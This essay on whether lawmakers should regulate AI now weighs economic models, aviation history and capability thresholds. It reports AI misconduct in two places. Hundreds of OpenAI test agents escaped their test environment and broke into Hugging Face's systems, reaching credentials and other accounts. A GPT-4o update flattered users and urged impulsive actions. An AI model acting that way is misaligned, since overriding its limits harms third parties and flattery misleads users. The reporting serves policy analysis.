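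The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though it was still checking whether the attack had affected any customers' data. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on four other services, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Most of their 17,600 actions failed, and they issued every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI found no effect on its own products or customer data.

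OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

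This gives some support to step 1, since the agents were clumsy and misunderstood how their test worked, and OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it puts on public products. But there were hundreds of agents and they kept trying, so they did not need to be individually brilliant. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The work tests above measure one agent at a time, so they may understate what a thousand copies can do.

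METR's account covers mainly one week, OpenAI had the right to redact it, and the investigators needed error-prone AI agents to get through so much material. Still, its basic facts agree with what both companies have published. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. Outsiders know about this incident in such detail because OpenAI chose to tell them, and the newsletter Platformer pointed out that the company had no obligation to make so much public. OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it improved its safeguards. Within three weeks of METR's report, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. California has since sued OpenAI.

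Opponents of new rules can fairly argue that a law requiring stricter safety filters everywhere might have left Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, worse off. Its investigators first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, whose filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

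### Biology

Evidence about biological weapons is much weaker than evidence about hacking, and the best experiment so far favours step 1. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (a different Hong from Epoch's) gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory covering core skills needed to misuse biology. They published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Half the novices, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

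Those percentages are four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. It also doesn't show whether chatbots help trained biologists or what the models of late 2026 can do.

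The main evidence on newer models is in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

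These findings are compatible with the trial. A developer can decide that a model provides enough information to warrant precautions even if most beginners using it would still ruin the experiment. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with current models, though one would be far more informative than another written test.

### Hacking

Developers' own judgements about hacking count against the claim that today's systems are too weak to need new rules. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to find flaws in real software and combine them into working attacks without human help. That put it over the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the most advanced capability to selected partners. Astra also has a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

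Restricting access delays the spread of these capabilities, but possibly not for long. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, something comparable to Astra will be available to everyone by about spring 2027. This need not favour attackers, because software companies can use the same models to find and fix their flaws first. But an argument that relies on AI being weak has already failed, at least for hacking.

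### How "not soon" has done

The claim that AI isn't *near* human level is partly a claim about speed. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 30 years away can accept a much longer wait for new laws than someone who expects it in three. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI risk for years, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own forecasts, which were mostly bolder than other people's. The results in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, include the following:

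| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
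| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on national output and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies, whom critics often accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic. Most of what they predicted would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

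The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's seven. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

Some forecasters did expect too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. Their error was small compared with that of the 2054 forecast.

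These misses are less independent than they look in the table. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that he had half expected it to return to the older trend, so one wrong guess could produce several bad forecasts. Progress might still slow down, but anyone who opposes rules on the grounds that human-level AI is decades away now needs a reason other than the experts' earlier estimates.

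### AI as normal technology

Unlike in the other rows of the table, the forecasters in the last row were right. AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected, yet the economy looks much as it did before. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had offered an explanation in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their essay is the best modern successor to step 1, and its argument does not rely on AI being stupid.

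Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a technology can do from what it changes. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage takes time, and the last usually takes the longest. When factories first got electric motors, many owners put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big gains came almost 40 years later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings so that each machine had its own motor. Adoption is even slower in places like hospitals, where errors can kill and regulators demand evidence.

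Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to danger. An AI system can do serious harm only if it has power over something important, and people decide whether to give it that power. A company will normally try a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so most faults should show up while they can do little damage. They also think familiar controls, such as monitoring a system and limiting its access to what it needs, will work on AI better than many people fear.

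Good evidence supports the part about the economy. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters had expected but left the great majority of work untouched. Epoch's results suggest that one reason is the time needed for corrections. If a model's draft meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the rest, which can take as long as doing the job. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025), a reply published with the AI Futures Project, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that workers don't wait for their institutions, since doctors and programmers had started using chatbots on their own. This is true, but occasionally asking a chatbot a question changes far less than reorganising a hospital around it would.

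A more serious problem is that adoption might not stay gradual. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped one basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A small improvement might turn a model that is almost good enough, and so saves little labour, into one that takes over the task within weeks. Slow adoption in 2025 would then be poor evidence of how quickly adoption will happen in 2028.

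Slow adoption protects people only from harms that arrive through adoption, and the Hugging Face attack did not arrive that way. The prototype that led the attack had no customers. OpenAI had given it a hacking test, plenty of computing time and too little supervision, which was enough for this to happen. Criminals also don't need an organization's approval before they use a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI neglected the sort of ordinary controls they recommend, and that AI that finds software flaws also helps defenders. But they expect firms to discover a system's faults while it has little power, and in this case the victim discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

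In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean minor, since electricity was normal in their sense and changed nearly everything. That November, they published a list of points on which they agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author. All of them expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some mundane tasks, which is a fair description of 2026. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if developers built and deployed "strong AGI", able to take over most human work, in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor think that unlikely, but their reassurance depends on it not happening, and results like TasteVal's make that less certain.

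They are also less opposed to regulation than their place in the debate suggests. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, and would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against hacking, whoever the attacker is. But in the joint list they support transparency, auditing and incident reporting by AI companies, and call on governments to build the capacity to track what those companies are doing.

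## Should lawmakers wait until harm appears?

Even if today's AI systems were too weak to need new rules, waiting would be safe only if lawmakers could notice when the systems became dangerous, agree on a rule and bring it into force before anything terrible happened. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

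The Collingridge dilemma is that a new technology is easy to change only before people know what it will do. In 1905 a city could easily have kept cars out, but few people foresaw smog or the out-of-town shopping centre. By 1965 the effects were obvious, but millions of people lived in houses they could reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that a young technology's effects are hard to predict because the technology is still changing. Many of its effects appear only after people build it into products and use them widely.

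Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes advice on how to handle it. He suggested that people who can't predict the results of a decision should prefer one whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, trying a chatbot in ten schools is a good decision, while publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is risky because nobody can recall the copies. But a new government agency can also be hard to get rid of, a point that opponents of early rules emphasize.

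### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They therefore urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand it and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatures, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

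John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had directed the development of the steam engine, and he thought the people who directed the development of nuclear power had destroyed it.

Cochrane thinks AI matters, and said on a Cato Institute podcast that he hoped it would be one of the defining technologies of the age. But he sees no sign of mass job losses in an economy with 4.1% unemployment, and he thinks governments can react in real time if such losses come. He had made the general case for waiting in a 2024 essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, which Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*. He argued that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a major invention. Looms, cars and aeroplanes all had dangerous side effects, he wrote, but "there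 has always been time to learn," and people dealt with the problems as they appeared.

In the essay's conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane responds to Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who later signed the July statement. Acemoglu had written that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences, so what AI might do needs urgent attention. Cochrane agrees that society is complex, but infers that regulators can't do anything useful about consequences that nobody can foresee.

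Waiting also lets lawmakers draw on what people learn in the meantime. In a March column excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen argued that an AI law passed by Congress in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders were then worried about autonomous agents, which had since become the main concern. He also thought the United States already had a kind of informal regulation, in which AI companies keep national security officials informed and avoid alarming them for fear of stricter rules. He expected this arrangement to break down eventually. Cowen signed the July statement four months later, but that doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, since the statement commits nobody to a particular law.

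The economics blogger Noah Smith refused to sign because of that vagueness. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong and Smith, 2026), he argues that nobody knows in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. James Watt couldn't have listed the uses of steam power in 1765, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace human radiologists shortly before hiring in the field boomed. Smith thinks doing nothing may well be right for jobs, but he wants action on security, where he considers the threat from AI severe.

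Smith's exception matters more than the dispute over the statement. Job losses usually build up over years and show up in monthly figures, and a government that notices them late can still pay benefits or retrain people. An attack on a power grid or an engineered epidemic does most of its damage before a legislature can meet. Cochrane's best examples are slow harms that leave time for repair, but his essay includes an exception. He writes that the world has "almost certainly" just had its first pandemic caused by an engineered virus, and that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, was what needed regulating. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, but if Cochrane is right, there was no time to learn from the harm before it killed millions of people.

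Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but his claim can easily be assessed without relying on his authority.

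### Who wanted to regulate aeroplanes?

People who want lawmakers to wait often compare AI with early aviation. In October 2023 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating leading AI models then would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before they had been invented (interview carried by Today in the Markets). He later mocked the urgency of controlling superhuman AI by comparing it to someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at near the speed of sound (Decision Management Community, *Yann LeCun*). Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel, and he points out that nobody told Orville Wright how to set his flaps.

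LeCun's choice of 1925 is awkward for his argument because the United States passed a law regulating aviation the next year. In September 1925, a board under the banker Dwight Morrow began hearings for President Calvin Coolidge on what the government should do about aviation. It heard 99 witnesses, half of them fliers, and reported just over a month later. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, investigate accidents and maintain navigation beacons.

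Much of the pressure for the Act came from people who wanted to make money from flying. They feared that unregulated aircraft and untrained pilots would lead to disaster, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's biography of the first federal aviation regulator. Industry leaders believed the aeroplane couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal action, the agency says elsewhere. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an airline business that had no liability insurance and was distrusted by the public. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate. The aircraft makers were suspicious of one another, the lobby often couldn't agree, and several earlier bills had failed.

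The first rules, issued on 31 December 1926, were short. Aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and a number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences too. Anyone who applied by the spring deadline could operate as before until July 1927.

Cochrane is right that a detailed aviation code written in 1910 would have been nonsense. The first federal rules came twenty-three years after the Wrights' first powered flight, and the Morrow board admitted that "no solution proposed at this time can be lasting". LeCun is also right that nobody in 1925 could have made a jet safe, but Congress could regulate without knowing how, because it set up an office to inspect the aeroplanes of the day and let that office change its rules as aeroplanes changed.

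Governments had decades of practice in certifying aircraft by the time the first jet airliner, the British-built Comet, entered service in 1952. Even so, certification tests missed the metal fatigue that caused two Comets to break up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. This supports Cochrane's view that people learn from experience what they can't foresee. But institutions for grounding aircraft and investigating crashes already existed, so British officials could ground the Comet at once, and investigators had the powers and skills to find the cause.

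Aviation could rely on learning from crashes because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground, and other aircraft keep flying. A fault in an AI model, however, is present in every copy. Plans can also spread between agents, as they did within days among the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face. If most AI accidents turn out to be small and separate, aviation is a fair guide, and waiting for the first few would do little harm. If not, the best lesson from aviation is that an inspectorate is useful before anyone knows exactly what it will have to inspect.

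The story also gives some support to people who distrust regulators. In 1930, after leaving office, MacCracken chaired a series of meetings about who should get the government's airmail routes. Three big airlines got most of the contracts, smaller operators protested, and a Senate inquiry followed.

### When slower adoption pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster will strike at an unknown date. Sectors that use it will then want to go back to the old one, but some will be unable to. For example, secondary schools may be unable to remove chatbots once teaching depends on them.

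Two assumptions drive the results. The damage grows with the technology's power, because a system that writes better also writes better propaganda. And people learn simply by waiting. Suppose μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were. Each quiet year is then mildly good news, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch when

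αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would get today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back, where η is the chance of being stuck. The bracket is the value of everything the sector would then lose in future, where δ is the damage, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

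The best path is usually to adopt the new technology slowly at first, then faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The initial chance of disaster is 20%. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and leave half the sectors stuck with the new technology, with damage of one to five times a sector's output. Under their learning rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

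If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

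The forty-year figure comes from an example and is not a forecast or recommendation for AI. The example assumes the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so hurrying early on gains little. The mathematics also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, 4% in the example, which rules out the explosive growth many people expect from advanced AI. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution about their conclusions. Their reason for going slowly, that some mistakes are permanent, still applies to AI, with human extinction as the extreme case.

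Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A separate tax for each sector would solve both problems, but a single tax on all sectors can't generally correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors use the technology freely and high-risk ones wait until it has proved fairly safe. This is closer to Huang's advice to regulate the products than to licensing AI models.

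Cochrane would presumably object to the model's assumption that the planner relaxes restrictions as soon as the evidence improves. He complains that Europe kept genetically modified crops out for a generation on vague fears, and that much the same happened to nuclear power. If restrictions tend to outlast the fears behind them, early rules can be permanent mistakes too, and irreversibility is a reason against regulating early as well as against waiting.

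### When adoption teaches

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questioned the assumption that people learn about AI's harms just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only if people use the technology. His model has two periods. Full use brings a known benefit in each period, but if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does damage that exceeds the benefit. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to learn whether it is harmful before the second.

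Suppose the benefit is 1, the possible damage is 3, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. At a 35% chance of harm, using AI for one period is a slightly losing bet, since 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But full use also reveals the truth. There is a 65% chance that AI is safe, and people can then enjoy the second period's benefit, which is worth another 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. If they can abandon AI after bad news, the right choice is to adopt it fully at once. With these numbers that remains true up to about a 49% chance of harm. (The formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his own payoff equation needs a plus.)

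If nobody can abandon AI once they have adopted it, then in Gans's model, with the same numbers, it is best to adopt it for about 46% of uses at first. Those uses then provide evidence about whether AI is harmful. At a 25% chance of harm, the best initial share is about 78%, although someone who couldn't learn from such evidence would adopt AI for every use.

| How people learn about harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't undo adoption |
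|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt later, pessimists sooner |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt later, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefit to exceed the harm even without learning more. The table compares each choice with what would happen if nobody learned anything.

So whether the economics favours waiting or acting depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports Gans's view that the effects of AI on education, misinformation and jobs are hard to assess without real use. He seems right about those, and we would learn little about how chatbots affect pupils from a long ban on them in schools. But a developer can test whether a model is able to hack a hospital without releasing it to customers. People learned a great deal about agents from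 the Hugging Face attack before the prototype behind it had any users, although the test environment failed to contain the prototype.

Gans still sees a role for government. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar policy by studying a different problem, in which a regulator doesn't know how firms learn about risk. The policy with the best worst-case outcome combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on how much firms may experiment.

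In the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, the planner responds to bad news at once, but a real legislature first has to draft, amend and vote on a bill.

### What changes while a bill becomes law

That delay matters because AI systems can improve substantially before a law takes effect. If a measured ability doubles every d months and a law takes L months to pass and come into force, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) by then. For a law that takes 24 months, the factor is 4 if the ability doubles every year, 16 if it doubles every six months, and 256 if it doubles every three months, the pace TasteVal found for choosing experiments.

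Twenty-four months is not especially slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. The original proposal had no rules for such models, and lawmakers added them later. California's transparency law took effect only about a year after it was introduced. In American aviation, bills failed for years before the Morrow board first met, and the first regulations came 15 months after that meeting.

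This calculation leaves out a lot. It tracks how long an agent can work without help, which is not a direct measure of danger. An agent that can work 16 times longer may be hardly more harmful, or it may now be able to finish a serious attack. The trend could also change. Defenders use better AI too, and adoption can lag behind ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. Governments have faster tools than statutes, such as executive orders, and judges can apply old law to a new case immediately, at least for those who can afford the lawsuit. The calculation also counts time only from when lawmakers begin work, and they may first spend years agreeing that there is a problem.

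The factor of 16 is just as much a problem for people who want rules now. A law written for the systems of January 2025 that took effect in January 2027 would fit systems one-sixteenth as advanced as those then in use. This is Cowen's complaint about a 2024 law. Rapid progress is therefore a good argument for starting early, but not for writing laws that go into much detail about today's systems.

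### Amodei's change of view

Dario Amodei has moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting binding ones, and he explains the move partly by the Collingridge dilemma. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, he writes that Anthropic already thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control. But nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. In 2025 Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which would at least produce the evidence for better rules later.

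By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now wants the most capable models to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and wants the government to be able to block or withdraw those that fail.

In September, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce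 the risk. He changed his mind over the summer because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-like access, which Anthropic has promised to accept. After that, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to bring in countries such as China.

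Cochrane could accept much of this history, because Amodei held off while the problem was vague and acted once it was concrete, which is roughly what Cochrane recommends. But they disagree about what has to be concrete. Cochrane wants to see effects in the economy, and his test for regulation starts with a documented market failure. Amodei thinks it is enough that a system can do serious damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. It is reasonable to discount that figure, since he gives no calculation for it and the actual attack did little damage. But waiting to see whether he is right means taking the risk.

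Amodei's timetable also has a problem. If a binding law takes two years, tests needed in mid-2026 required a bill in mid-2024, when by his own account nobody knew how to write it. He concedes that the steps governments are taking now are at least a year behind the technology.

### Rules that wait for an ability

Lawmakers can get around this by passing a rule early that applies only when a model reaches a set level of ability. For example, in 2024 Congress could have required any model that can, without human help, find flaws in real software and combine them into a working attack to pass an outside test before release. The rule would have cost developers almost nothing for two years. It would have started to apply in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra could do this. Someone who believes that AI will stay weak has little reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect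 it never to apply.

Lawmakers could have written the rule in 2024 without unusual foresight. Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary policies of this type in 2023, and both policies listed biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action among the dangers to test for. The companies building agents were already worried about them. Cowen is right that few outsiders were, and nobody seems to have planned for a thousand agents on a message board.

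Most existing laws use a trigger that is easier to measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that American bills often set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, sometimes with one for cost or revenue. Developers can estimate the amount of computing before training starts, and inspectors can check it. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. The drug-design program that proposed nerve agents needed very little computing. Better methods also produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold gradually exempts more capable models.

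Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but in practice its proposal relies partly on computing power and money. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Outsiders would test whether these models could be used for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and whether they could escape control or speed up AI development. The June 2026 White House order relies more directly on capability. It tells agencies to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which frontier models it covers, though companies take part voluntarily, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

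Measuring a model's ability is hard partly because the result depends on how the model is tested. The same model may fail a hacking test on its own but pass it with better tools or more time. Testing a single agent would also have underestimated the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the threshold is a test score, developers can also train for the test or stop just below the threshold.

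More accurate tests take longer. The results of the laboratory trial with novices came out about half a year after the trial, and by then developers had released newer models. If abilities double every six months, a test that takes half a year measures systems half as capable as those on sale when it ends. A written exam takes an afternoon, but it can't show whether someone could carry out the steps at a laboratory bench. Lawmakers would have to choose between quick tests, which would trigger regulation too easily, and accurate tests, which would trigger it late.

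Developers currently do most of the measuring, so they would be deciding whether an expensive rule applies to them. When OpenAI published its own proposal for federal oversight in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the thresholds and the bodies to assess models against them mostly did not exist yet. OpenAI's plan did not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's let the government do so.

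A trigger that applies only at release would also not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the prototype. To cover a case like that, the rule would have to apply to models used inside a lab, and someone would have to be there to check. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do this job, but few people are qualified for it, and training more also takes time.

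## Do customers reward safe AI and punish harmful AI?

Without new laws, developers need some other reason to be careful, and the first one offered in the market argument is the risk of losing customers. When a product turns out to be defective, buyers hear about it and go elsewhere, and the seller loses more in future sales than it saved by being careless. A seller that expects this will take care from the start.

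### What a good name is worth

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is strong enough. A firm keeps its promises about quality if breaking them would cost it more in future profit than it would gain. In simple form, cutting quality pays when

G > q × π/r

G is the one-off gain from cutting quality, such as the money a developer saves by skipping a round of safety tests. π is the yearly profit the firm earns from its good reputation, and r is its discount rate. A profit of π every year forever is worth π/r today. q is the chance that customers find out about the cut in quality.

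Suppose a developer's good reputation brings in $100 million a year and the discount rate is 10%. If customers are certain to find out that the developer skipped tests, it stands to lose $1 billion. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is $200 million. That is enough to stop it from skipping tests to save $50 million, but not if skipping them lets it launch early and earn an extra $300 million.

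This means the firm has to charge more than its costs, because a firm that only breaks even has no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler therefore expected prices in such markets to be higher than under perfect competition. They also thought heavy advertising could be a good sign, since a company can't recover what it has spent on its brand if customers leave. This reasoning implies that the biggest AI developers are the safest to buy from. A lab that expects to earn $10 billion a year has $100 billion at stake, while a start-up may have almost nothing. This is awkward for people like Andreessen, who want the market to regulate itself and to be full of start-ups.

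The formula probably overstates the threat. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers share what they know at no cost, and a firm that cheats loses all of them. If only a quarter leave, the $200 million falls to $50 million. The formula also treats the profit as permanent. If there is a 30% chance each year that a rival with a better AI model will take the business anyway, the firm should discount future profits at roughly 40%, and its good name is worth $250 million instead of $1 billion. Growth has the opposite effect. If profits rise by 5% a year, the good name is worth $2 billion.

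### When customers get what they need

Some of the best evidence for the market argument is that making a model more useful often makes it better behaved. In 2022 OpenAI trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters preferred one of them to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new models also made up facts less often and produced somewhat less abusive text. OpenAI built ChatGPT with the same method, so the first hugely popular chatbot owed part of its success to training that also made it safer.

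Business buyers should strengthen this effect. An agent that deletes a client's files or reports tests it never ran is both unsafe and a bad purchase. A company that builds a product on a model sees thousands of the model's answers and can count the wrong ones. It can often switch to another developer's model fairly easily. It is also likely to ask about reliability before signing a contract, because its own customers will blame it for mistakes.

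Ordinary users can get quick results too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it more sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update, sooner than any legislature could have acted.

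But customers had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings of its answers, according to The Decoder (2025). Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so the company went ahead. OpenAI promised in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible fix, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and users can be satisfied for a long time with something that does them no good.

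### What buyers can't see

Anyone could see that GPT-4o was flattering people once it praised a terrible idea. Many defects are harder to spot, and a numerical version of Akerlof's used-car example shows how much damage hidden defects can do. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000. Buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every owner ought to sell.

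But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of $10,000, owners will sell only if their cars are worth less than that to them. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the best cars won't sell, and the average car still on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price, and in the end nobody sells a car.
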